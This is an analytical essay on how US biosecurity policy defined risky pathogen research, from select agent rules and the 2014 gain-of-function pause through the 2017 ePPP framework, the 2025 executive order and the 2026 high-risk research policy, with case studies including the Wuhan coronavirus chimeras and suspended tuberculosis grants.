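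Interviews give a better idea of how the rules could slow research and make it more expensive. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that some scientists said their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money was going on guards, cameras and walls. Scientists had to record exact volumes when moving drops of a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, had waited nine months for a German institute to send a virus that had killed an American soldier. She recalled that clearance to enter a maximum-containment laboratory had taken about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months before they could train even in a lower-level one. Some of that delay came from the Army's own rules, which went further than the law.

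Surveys suggest a similar but smaller problem. Morse cites one from 2004 and 2005 in which over 20% of select agent researchers reported that the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had used research funds for security upgrades. Still, 93.4% of investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

The benefit of the rules to the country is difficult to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, of a fungus that a commercial carrier had apparently destroyed. The rules may have prevented thefts, or thefts may already have been rare. Many select agents also occur in nature, where a trained person could collect them without access to a registered laboratory.

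For years the same controls applied to every select agent, regardless of how likely anyone was to use it as a weapon. A 2010 executive order led officials to designate 13 agents as Tier 1, with stricter security, and the DURC policy drew on much the same group two years later. Removing agents from a list has proved harder than adding them. *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper, notes that the government has published no criteria for removing a select agent or moving one out of Tier 1, and that the only two changes to Tier 1 had been additions. It argues that the extra cost of the controls discourages research that could make these agents less dangerous. For instance, an effective new vaccine ought to be a reason to relax the controls on a pathogen, but those controls make the vaccine more expensive to develop.

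### Projects that stopped

The funding pause that the US government announced in October 2014 affected far fewer scientists than either list, but its effect on them was more abrupt. *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), issued by the US health department (HHS), defined the affected research by a short list of viruses and an outcome. It withheld new federal money from gain-of-function projects that officials could reasonably expect to give influenza, SARS or MERS viruses "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". MERS, or Middle East respiratory syndrome, is a coronavirus disease.

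Testing of natural viruses could still be funded, unless the tests were likely to make a virus more dangerous. In a set of questions and answers that November, HHS added that the pause did not cover studies of isolated genes or computer modelling, and that "influenza" meant any influenza virus, including mild strains. Work under federal contracts had to stop. Scientists with grants could keep using money they already had, but officials asked them to pause voluntarily.

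NIH first identified 18 projects that might meet the definition. In a briefing for Congress, *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, Shea (2014) compares that number with the 1,008 grants that NIAID alone issued in fiscal year 2013 and concludes that the impact was probably concentrated in a narrow field.

Within that field, the wording covered some work that few people would associate with pandemics. The trigger referred to mammals, which include mice. Discover magazine explained that natural MERS virus had no small-animal model, so researchers had to adapt the virus before they could study the disease in small laboratory animals. Altering a virus so that it makes mice ill enhances its ability to cause disease in a mammal, even if the aim is to test a treatment. KBIA (2014), a public radio station, reported that Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS at the University of Maryland,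 told the government's biosecurity advisers that this was "potentially the worst time" for such a pause. About a dozen more people had caught the virus in the preceding weeks.

At the same meeting, the flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said that NIH had told her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses. Only days earlier, the announcement had exempted tests of natural viruses, and HHS confirmed in its November answers that surveillance should generally continue. It looks as though officials under pressure applied their own criteria too broadly at first, and the scientists who received the letters had to resolve the confusion with them.

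The head of the funding agency could exempt a project by finding in writing that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Epstein stresses the word "urgently", which excluded research that was necessary but could wait for a new policy. A MERS model during an outbreak had a good claim to urgency, and *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reports that NIH had let some MERS and flu studies resume by late December 2014.

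The pause ultimately affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exemptions over the following years, all for work on flu or MERS. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* attributes these figures to Francis Collins, NIH's director at the time. Collins thought the other 11 studies were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended, and expected researchers who still wanted to do them to reapply. The pause therefore effectively cancelled about half the projects. HHS had planned to finish its review in less than a year, but NIH did not lift the pause until 19 December 2017, more than three years after it began.

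Researchers mostly described the harm from the pause as delay. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Paul Duprex of Boston University spoke of colleagues' work in limbo and the time they had spent justifying it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the ferret experiments, said that during the pause his team had looked for mutations that help a bird flu enzyme work in mammalian cells, using a system with no live virus. Now it would propose putting those mutations into whole viruses. His account could be evidence that the pause held up useful science, or that it pushed a leading laboratory towards a safer method that still produced results. Kawaoka evidently did not regard the safer method as a full substitute.

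Shea had also warned that scientists might leave the field and that the experiments might move to countries with fewer restrictions. Nobody seems to have published a count of either, and such a count would be hard to interpret with 21 projects and no comparison group.

The pause also left borderline cases for officials to decide one at a time. HHS had explained that any influenza virus counted as influenza, but it did not say in its announcement or its answers how closely a bat coronavirus had to resemble SARS to count as a SARS virus. In 2016, NIAID wrote to the holder of a coronavirus grant that supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The letter, published by the campaigning legal group Judicial Watch (2022), said that an aim called "Testing predictions of CoV inter-species transmission" appeared to fall under the pause, and that NIAID could not release the next year's money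 until it had decided. An NIH committee let the experiments go ahead despite concerns among its members, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*.

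## Rules that describe the dangerous outcome

In May 2016, while the pause on some gain-of-function funding was still in force, the government's biosecurity advisers on the NSABB proposed a trigger based on the expected outcome of the research rather than the starting pathogen. Officials would ask whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to generate a pathogen that was likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. A laboratory working on an obscure bat virus would face the same test as one working on H5N1. Epstein calls this change a significant advance, because earlier US rules on dual-use research had all depended on lists.

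The White House adopted the test in guidance from January 2017. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) put it into practice that December, which ended the pause for the department's own grants. Both documents used the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" (ePPP) instead of "gain-of-function".

### What the 2017 wording required

A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely to spread easily, widely and uncontrollably among people, and also likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death. It counted as *enhanced* if it resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Pathogens from nature never counted as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

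Epstein points out that under the rule, the starting point could be any pathogen, even one that did not infect people. The name sounds as if the scientist must begin with a potential pandemic pathogen and then enhance it. H5N1 did not pass from person to person before the ferret experiments, so a scientist who misread the name could have concluded that the rule would not apply to them.

Requiring high virulence as well as high transmissibility also risked leaving out viruses that kill a small share of a very large number of people. A hypothetical virus that infects 3 billion people and kills one in 200 would cause 15 million deaths, while one that infects 10,000 people and kills half of them would cause 5,000. Only the second is highly virulent in the ordinary sense. It is unclear how the definition applied even to the virus that causes COVID-19. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report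 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives it as an example of a pandemic pathogen, but Epstein describes it as only modestly virulent.

The funding agency decided whether a project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an ePPP. If so, a group at HHS with expertise in fields such as security, law and ethics assessed the project against eight criteria, including whether a safer method could answer the same question. This policy also included the seven effects from the 2012 policy, but only as reasons for extra care once a review had begun. The group then sent the agency a recommendation, which GAO describes as non-binding.

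GAO found that HHS had given agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". Two officials could therefore read the same proposal and disagree about whether to refer it, and HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended that HHS write a standard. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) lists the recommendation as still not implemented as of December 2025.

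The board had expected that disease surveillance and vaccine development would *generally* not need review, but it wanted a review of any such study that would generate a pathogen with both dangerous properties. The White House turned the general expectation into an exemption, and HHS kept it. For example, vaccine developers often need strains that grow quickly. If such a strain also became a pandemic threat, the board would have wanted a review, but the strain would not have counted as an ePPP under the framework.

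### Four reviews in about seven years

HHS reviewed four projects under the framework, all of which NIH had referred. *Research Reviews*, the official record kept by ASPR, the department's preparedness agency, shows that two of them were older than the framework. Both were about how bird flu viruses become transmissible between mammals. They had passed peer review in 2013, and the 2014 pause had stopped their gain-of-function experiments. HHS found both acceptable with changes, and NIAID released the money in 2019.

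That leaves only two new proposals, one from 2019 and one from 2024. According to ASPR, the reviewers found the ePPP parts of both unacceptable as proposed. NIAID funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one. GAO reported instead that the reviewers found the 2019 work acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH funded it only after the scientists switched to other methods. In both accounts, the scientists got no money to make an enhanced pathogen.

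Epstein reports that the low number surprised people who helped write the policy. For comparison, NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the DURC list. Many of those could never have been ePPP research, since a toxin such as botulinum cannot spread from person to person, but the list also included bird flu.

Some virologists would expect a low number. *Virology under the Microscope* argued that the vast majority of virology experiments could not enhance a virus's pandemic potential, and that the rare exceptions already faced stringent oversight. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop at which advocates and opponents of this research agreed that it was a very small fraction of biology. They are probably right,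 but a very small fraction of all biological research could still be many more than four projects, and the exceptions face stringent oversight only if somebody recognises them as exceptions.

The definition may have affected more projects than the four that HHS reviewed. A committee at NIAID screens proposals before referring them to HHS. According to GAO, scientists whose work the committee flags can proceed to the HHS review, change or remove the flagged experiments, or submit a new proposal. If a scientist removes the experiments, the rule has changed the research, but HHS does not count the project among those it reviewed. HHS does not publish how often this happens.

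### The 63 respondents

In March and April 2024, Gillum and colleagues surveyed biosafety and biosecurity staff, asking whether their workplace conducted research that "may generate" ePPPs. Of those surveyed, 63 said yes, 254 said no, 44 did not know, and 159 did not answer.

By then, the only two projects that HHS had approved were over. On the official record, nobody was using HHS money to do ePPP research when 63 people said that their workplaces did such research. Either of Epstein's two explanations, a misunderstood term or research escaping review, could account for this.

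There is good reason to suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question. The name is easy to misread, and more research "may" generate such a pathogen than experts would reasonably anticipate to generate one. The survey paper itself uses "ePPP" to include potential pandemic pathogens that nobody has enhanced. A respondent whose colleagues grew a natural pandemic flu strain might have said yes, even though the framework excluded such strains.

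About 32% of respondents from institutions with five or more biosafety and biosecurity staff said yes, compared with 4% of those with only one. This could be evidence that confusion about the rules was not the main cause, since larger teams presumably know the rules better and might be expected to make fewer mistakes. But larger teams also tend to work at institutions with more pathogen research, where a confused respondent has more projects to misclassify.

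A third possibility is that many of the 63 were right about the research and that HHS had no duty to review it. The framework did not cover projects without HHS funding and exempted vaccine work. Among respondents who answered yes or no, roughly 23% of commercial respondents said yes, about the same share as academic ones, and companies often pay for their own research.

The survey can't show which explanation is correct because it did not collect the names of the projects, pathogens or funders. To find out, someone would have to collect descriptions of the projects the 63 had in mind and ask several experts to apply the 2017 definition independently. If the experts agreed that few projects qualified, most of the respondents had probably misunderstood the term. If they agreed that many did, someone would then need to check who had funded those projects and whether NIH had seen them. If the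 experts disagreed, the main problem would be the wording of the definition.

The survey suggests that ePPP oversight was short of money. Academic respondents rated its financial support at 1.83 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the select agent programme, which institutions must follow by law.

### The coronavirus chimeras in Wuhan

NIH applied two different triggers to the same research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and reached the same conclusion both times. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, held the NIH grant. Its partners in Wuhan made chimeras, which are viruses that combine parts of different viruses. They gave a bat coronavirus called WIV1 the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses. Coronaviruses use these proteins to enter cells. The researchers then tested the chimeras in mice that had the human version of the protein the spike attaches to.

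When NIH considered the work in 2016, the pause covered influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. EcoHealth's head, Peter Daszak, argued that the pause did not apply because the chimeras were only SARS-like. He added that WIV1 had never been shown to infect people, and that an earlier study suggested the chimeras would not be more harmful to animals.

U.S. Right to Know, which obtained the emails, reports that an NIH programme officer put the question to more than a dozen colleagues. Linda Lambert, a branch chief at NIAID, replied that the SARS-like work was "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in a proposal to make MERS chimeras, but thought Daszak had promised adequate safeguards. Several colleagues replied briefly that they agreed or had no concerns.

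NIH allowed the experiments on the condition that the team stop and report it if any chimera grew to more than ten times the level of the backbone virus. By the time NIH renewed the grant, the 2017 framework was in effect. The framework named no viruses, so it no longer mattered whether a virus was SARS or only similar to it. NIH still decided that the project fell outside the framework too, and kept the tenfold condition.

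That condition was a small outcome-based rule. It had a practical advantage over the framework because the scientists would measure how a chimera behaved, so nobody had to predict it. But NIH depended on them to report the result. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant showed that one chimera had been far more infectious than WIV1 in the mice, and had at times exceeded the limit. HHS suspended the grant in 2024, partly because EcoHealth had not stopped the work and reported the result immediately. The limit was numerical but still left room for argument, because Epstein describes it as a limit on growth in culture, and this result came from mice.

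Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of such research, called Lambert's reading a "deliberate misrepresentation" of the pause. Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, told Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition. He and Senator Rand Paul shouted at each other about this at a hearing in July 2021. They could both have been right because, as Epstein explains, Paul used "gain-of-function" for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required departmental review.

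Epstein concludes that NIH was within its rights because the framework required so much subjective judgement. This is a better defence of the officials than of the framework's wording. If an agency can reasonably reach either answer, it is hard for critics to show that it broke the rule or for the agency to show that it complied. The dispute is separate from the question of how COVID-19 began, because the viruses in this project were genetically too different to have produced the pandemic virus.

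### Boston's hybrid of two COVID-19 viruses

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University released a study of a virus they had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant on the original COVID-19 virus. They tested it in mice that are unusually vulnerable to COVID-19. Omicron made the mice only mildly ill, but the hybrid killed 80% of them. The original virus was at least as deadly as the hybrid.

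So whether the scientists had enhanced a pathogen depends on which parent virus one compares the hybrid with. The university compared it with the original virus and said the research had not made the virus more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had long criticised risky virus research, said the experiments were unquestionably gain-of-function, although he noted that the term also covers much harmless work. The 2017 definition refers to enhancing "a pathogen" but does not specify which parent to use as the baseline when a virus has two. Reviewers would also have had to decide whether any version of the COVID-19 virus was "highly virulent".

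They never got that far because the team had not consulted NIAID, although the university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiments. The university said that it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIAID's grants had only helped to develop some of the tools. Emily Erbelding, a senior NIAID official, told the news site STAT that the grant applications had not described this work and that the institute would have wanted to discuss it in advance. The framework left the decision to the funding agency, but the university had in effect made it before the agency knew a decision was needed.

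### The mpox proposal at NIH

In 2022, Bernard Moss, a virologist at NIAID, told *Science* about a plan to move genes from a more lethal type of mpox virus into the type that was then spreading around the world. He wanted to find out why one was so much deadlier than the other. GAO gives a fatality rate of 10% for the more lethal type and describes the other as rarely fatal. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, warned that if the altered virus escaped, it could cause a much deadlier epidemic.

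Republican investigators on the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported in 2024 that an NIH committee had approved the experiment in 2015. They accused NIH and HHS of misleading Congress about the approval. NIH maintained that nobody had carried out the experiment.

In 2015, neither the DURC policies nor the pause applied to this work, because they did not name mpox. The 2017 framework had no list, so it could have applied, but whether it did would not have been obvious. Mpox spreads mainly through close contact, which counts against calling it "highly transmissible", but it was causing a global outbreak at the time. The worry was that the hybrid would combine the deadliness of one type with the other's ability to spread, though one could argue that it would be no deadlier than a virus already found in nature.

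This case also raised a conflict of interest, because NIH employed the scientist, paid for the research and judged its risks. GAO explains that an NIH committee also decides whether to refer projects from NIH's own laboratories to the department.

### The wider policy of 2024

HHS asked the NSABB to review the rules again in February 2022. The board recommended covering pathogens that were *moderately* or highly transmissible and *moderately* or highly virulent. COVID-19 had shown how much damage a virus could do without being highly virulent. The board also wanted to end the exemptions.

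In May 2024, the White House published a policy that combined the DURC and ePPP rules and adopted much of this advice. It replaced the term "ePPP" with "pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential", which makes it clearer that the starting organism doesn't have to be a pandemic threat. The table compares the three versions of the test, using Epstein's account of the 2016 and 2024 versions.

| | Board's proposal, 2016 | HHS framework, 2017 | White House policy, 2024 |
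|---|---|---|---|
| Spread among people | Likely highly transmissible, and likely to spread widely and uncontrollably | Same as 2016 | Likely to spread widely and uncontrollably |
| Severity | Likely highly virulent, and likely to cause significant illness or death | Same as 2016 | Likely to cause moderate to severe disease or death |
| Further condition | None | None | May pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security |
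| Surveillance and vaccine work | Reviewed if it would create such a pathogen | Exempt | Reviewed if it would create such a pathogen |
| Link to a real threat (a condition for funding) | The pathogen could arise naturally | The pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic | None |

The policy also defined "reasonably anticipated", using the "non-trivial likelihood" wording that the 2026 policy repeated. This came closer to the standard GAO had asked for, but the definition still gave no number.

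Epstein expected the new test to cover more research without including much that did not deserve scrutiny. But *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a 2023 response to the board's recommendations, warned that without a clear account of which experiments needed review, "abundant unnecessary review will obstruct critical research".

Epstein objected mainly to the change in the last row of the table. The White House had dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, which barred funding for making a pandemic pathogen that was unlikely to arise naturally. Reviewers still had to find that the benefits justified the risks, but Epstein feared scientists could now argue that basic knowledge might someday prove valuable enough to justify almost any risk.

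Epstein also found two gaps in the trigger. It covered changes to "any pathogen", so it did not apply to turning a harmless microbe into a pandemic threat. It also covered re-creating extinct pathogens but not creating entirely new ones. Epstein says these might one day include pathogens designed with AI tools and "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life and which might evade immune systems. He thought neither was likely to be possible soon, but that small wording changes would close both gaps. The policy also did not cover research done without government funding.

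*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who would have to apply the policy. The participants supported its aims but found the text repetitive and hard to follow. They asked how to interpret words such as "directly", "reasonably" and "likely". One suggested stating levels of confidence, as intelligence agencies do. Several asked for real cases to show scientists, with an explanation of why each was worrying.

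Some of them feared that the policy would cover almost everything. One participant pointed out scientists at their university altered the host range of ordinary laboratory microbes "all the time", and dreaded having to review every strain of *E. coli* on campus. This was probably a misreading, because the part of the policy on changes in host range applied only to certain pathogens. But if a specialist could misread the policy that badly, busy scientists filling in a grant application probably would too.

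Another participant thought the 2017 definitions were clearer, though GAO had criticised the 2017 framework for its vagueness. The participant may have been more used to them, or may have preferred a narrow rule with vague edges to a broad one. The group also discussed going back to a list of pathogens. One person said people needed the guidance a list would give, but worried they would assume anything not on it was safe.

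Gillum and colleagues chose the participants by invitation, and none of them had yet used the policy, so the workshop is better evidence of how people understood the text than of how well it would have worked. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it, which left little chance to see how it worked in practice.

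## What a broad definition did in 2025 and 2026

The executive order of 5 May 2025 gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. In the meantime, agencies were to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States. The replacement took 441 days, so for more than a year, a definition meant to last about four months determined which laboratories kept their funding.

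### Seven outcomes without a list of pathogens

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), usually called Executive Order 14292, defines dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research as research that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. It covers only activities that "could result in significant societal consequences" and that seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes: greater harmfulness, disrupted immunity, resistance to treatment or detection, greater stability or spread, a changed host range, a more susceptible human population, or the return of an extinct agent.

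The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the outcomes listed in the order resemble those in the earlier DURC policies. Most of them are nearly word for word the seven effects from 2012. The order applied them to any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2012 policy applied them to 15 agents. It also dropped an exception for disrupting immunity with a clinical or agricultural justification, which could have protected some vaccine research. Projects that met the new tests lost their funding, at least for a time, while those that met the old tests typically got a plan for reducing their risks.

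With the list gone, the phrase "significant societal consequences" had to separate a pandemic flu experiment from routine work on a skin bacterium, and the order doesn't define it. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how much depends on that phrase. Researchers put a gene from *Cryptococcus*, a fungus that can infect the brain, into baker's yeast. The altered yeast could cross a layer of cells from human brain blood vessels in a dish. Godbold and colleagues count this as DGOF research because the yeast gained a harmful ability, but it is hard to see how the yeast would disrupt a society.

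The definition also leaves unclear how its two steps fit together. If a project must satisfy both, a study of drug resistance is covered only if it also makes the microbe more harmful or more contagious. If the seven outcomes simply spell out what is covered, resistance alone is enough. The difference was important for anyone studying tuberculosis. Godbold and colleagues mention the requirement about pathogenicity or transmissibility in their text, but their summary table lists only the seven outcomes and the consequences test.

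### From the order to a list of grants

Two days after the order, NIH's *Implementation Update* asked grant holders to look for research that might qualify as DGOF and work out how to halt it safely. NIH also stopped accepting new applications for such research. In a second notice on 18 June, *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH said it would terminate DGOF projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend all others. Scientists had 12 days to review their own work and report anything NIH had missed. The notice repeated the order's definition without explaining it.

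The order let agency heads make exceptions as long as they reported them to the White House science office. NIH announced that it would not accept requests for exceptions. During the pause that began in 2014, about half of the affected projects eventually received one.

NIH's leadership asked NIAID, its infectious disease institute, for a list of projects that might meet the definition. NIAID staff drew up the list, then removed some projects after making their own assessment. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered a temporary pause for everything on the original list. This account comes from NIH's own social media post, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

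Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, put the total at more than 40 suspended awards, citing press reports. The group itself counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. A letter from Memoli to the White House flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. The group also cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe.

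Both sides therefore agree that staff shortened the list and that Memoli restored it. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate because the order left the final decision on each project to an oversight policy the White House had not yet written. Treatment Action Group thought NIH had ignored the people best qualified to judge.

The order and NIH's June notice called for the suspension of research that *met* the definition, but NIH paused research that *might* meet it, so any uncertainty counted against the scientist. There is a case for pausing research before judging it. NIAID's staff were assessing research that their own institute supported, and if one project on the list really could start an epidemic, delaying the others by a few months might be justified. But that depends on the length of the pause. When the suspensions became public in July 2025, the new policy was due by 2 September,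 but it didn't come out until July 2026.

### How a tuberculosis study could meet the definition

Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infection, about 1.3 million a year according to Treatment Action Group. NIH flagged 12 of the 22 suspended tuberculosis awards under the outcome that covers drug resistance. Most of the 22 projects used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and others were attempts to weaken the bacterium.

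Suppose a researcher wants to know how the bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic. She grows it with a low dose of the drug, collects the few cells that survive, and reads their DNA to see what changed. This shows only that a certain mutation and resistance occur together. Almost the only way to confirm that the mutation causes resistance is to put it into bacteria that the drug still kills and check whether they now survive. If they do, she has made a pathogen resistant to a useful treatment, which is one of the seven outcomes.

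The seven outcomes leave out facts that determine whether she has made anything dangerous. If patients already carry bacteria with the same mutation, her strain adds little risk. If the drug is new and resistance to it is still rare, an escaped strain could be a real setback. Treatment Action Group argues that the suspended studies address resistance that already exists. That is a good defence of research on strains from patients, but a weaker defence of studies that produce new mutants.

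Drug resistance is also the most common topic in the wider literature on such experiments. Godbold and colleagues found nearly 20,100 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Most were about human genes, in fields such as cancer and neurobiology. Only 145 appeared to involve DGOF research under the seven outcomes, and 59 of those were reviews or commentaries. Of the 86 that reported experiments, 47 were about drug resistance, more than half of them in *Candida* yeasts. An official who applies the seven outcomes literally will therefore find a lot of resistance research.

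Godbold and colleagues also collected 62 papers in which scientists moved a gene between species and the recipient gained an ability that can contribute to disease. Only a dozen used the phrase "gain of function," so searching for it would have missed most of them. Reviewers have to understand the biology of each project, and even then they may disagree. According to Godbold and colleagues, both NIH's science policy office and NIH-funded scientists reportedly struggled to apply the order's criteria uniformly.

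Opponents of the order worried about its breadth from the start. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* claimed that the order's terms could be used to stop a high school biology class. That claim is fair if one reads only the seven outcomes, since students sometimes give harmless bacteria a gene for antibiotic resistance. It ignores the consequences test, but that test must have seemed a poor safeguard after NIH decided to pause every potential case. In July 2025, ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations that were "alarmed" by the suspensions.

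Others saw merit in the order. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had criticised the Boston University experiment, cautiously supported it. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed parts of it but warned that it threatened crucial research. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) argued that earlier policies had lacked enforcement, transparency and top-down oversight. The record of the 2017 framework gives that complaint some support, but it doesn't explain why tuberculosis, which no earlier US policy on dual-use research had named, accounted for about half of the suspensions.

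### A ban and a second tier

The U.S. Government policy that replaced the 2024 rules is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes it as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. That is true of the DURC rules, but the 2017 framework had already dropped the list for pandemic pathogens. The combination of a very wide range of organisms with an outright funding ban is new.

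| | DURC policy, 2012 | Executive order, 2025 | New policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 15 named agents and toxins | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | Any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can do harm |
| Link to one of the seven outcomes | Produces it, aims to, or is reasonably likely to | Seeks or achieves it | *Banned:* seeks it, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it. *Reviewed:* could potentially result in it |
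| Test of harm | Others could directly misapply the results, with broad potential consequences | "Significant societal consequences", undefined | "Significant negative societal consequences", defined with examples |
| Effect on funding | Usually a plan to reduce the risk | Suspension, or termination in some foreign countries | Ban, or review by an independent board |

Under the policy, a microbe that damages crops, spoils food, degrades equipment or alters natural resources is also a biological agent, even if it doesn't harm people. The order had limited the outcome about susceptibility to human populations, but the policy extends it to animals and plants.

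The policy finally explains the consequences test. The research must be capable of causing substantial negative effects on at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses for an important farm commodity. Information can also cause the harm, so a published method might qualify even if the microbe never leaves the laboratory. These examples help with extreme cases, but they don't set a threshold for how bad a surge or a loss must be.

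The border between the two tiers is also vague. Research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is banned, while research that "could potentially" have one goes to the board. Officials defined "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood but didn't define "substantial". Suppose experts put the chance that an experiment will make a flu virus more transmissible at 5%. Most would probably call that non-trivial, but without a definition of "substantial", it is unclear whether the experiment would be banned or sent to the board.

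The second tier would not help the hypothetical tuberculosis researcher, because she *intends* to produce resistance, which is a listed outcome. If officials think the resistant strain could have significant negative consequences, they must refuse to fund her study. Otherwise, the study falls outside both tiers and needs no review by the board. To show why tuberculosis research matters, Treatment Action Group cites an outbreak in Kansas and Missouri that strained local government resources. An official could cite the same outbreak as evidence that an escaped strain could have significant negative consequences.

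A footnote might spare her from the ban, because it says to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, against the potential harm. Whether research counts as dangerous therefore depends partly on its benefits, so one of two equally risky experiments could be banned and the other allowed because it might lead to a new drug. The policy doesn't have the kind of blanket exemption for vaccine work that Epstein criticised, but the footnote brings back some of the same reasoning case by case.

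The board has less freedom than the group that reviewed projects under the 2017 framework. That group could recommend funding work on an enhanced pathogen if the benefits justified the risks. The new board has to make sure that no project meets the definition of DGOF research, and each project needs a plan that changes its experiments to rule that out.

### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

For most proposals, the scientist still makes the main decision, although the institution's contact officer certifies the application and the funding agency checks the scientist's answer for any proposal it is considering. As a further safeguard, the board may audit up to 25% of negative answers each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so the board can examine none if it has no staff for audits.

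The board will include specialists in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and it must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which should make its reasoning easier to examine than HHS's was. Agency heads can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the work is either necessary to respond to a declared emergency or critical to national security.

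Scientists must also keep checking their work once it is funded, and if a project may have become DGOF research, they must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. The rule addresses a weakness in the Wuhan grant, where the team was supposed to stop if a virus grew too well but did not report the result immediately. The rule still relies on scientists to report their own work.

An institution that doesn't comply can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science money. A scientist who fails to recognise unanticipated DGOF research faces the same maximum ban as one who deliberately gives a false "no". Grant terms will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained dishonestly.

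A scientist with a borderline project can answer "yes" and prepare a full assessment, or answer "no" and risk a five-year ban if officials later disagree. The safest choice may be to propose something else. A month before the policy was issued, Godbold and colleagues wrote that uncertainty about the order was probably already making scientists hesitant to submit important proposals. They did not estimate how many proposals were affected, which would be hard to do because there is no record of proposals that were never written.

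### Mirror organisms, computer designs and foreign laboratories

Epstein had pointed out that the 2024 policy did not cover mirror organisms. A footnote now includes them under the first of the seven outcomes, enhancing the harmful consequences of an agent. They fit awkwardly there because a mirror bacterium would be an entirely new organism, with no earlier version to enhance. Although the definition is based on outcomes, officials still had to name this danger to be sure of including it.

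Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy acknowledges the risks of AI in biology without banning its use in hazardous projects. The policy exempts purely computational work, including both the software and the designs it produces, but it applies once a proposal includes plans to make an agent that meets either definition. A White House group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

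The policy accepts elsewhere that information alone can have significant negative consequences. If a published laboratory method can be an information hazard, a published virus design can be one too, even when the scientist produced it on a computer without handling any biological agent. Still, a computer file can't infect anyone, and a ban on biological modelling would affect a great deal of harmless research.

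Much then depends on whether someone can turn a design into a physical virus. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online orders of synthetic DNA. NIH has since set a deadline of 13 July 2027 for its grant holders to start buying synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes. The requirement doesn't cover private buyers with no federal money.

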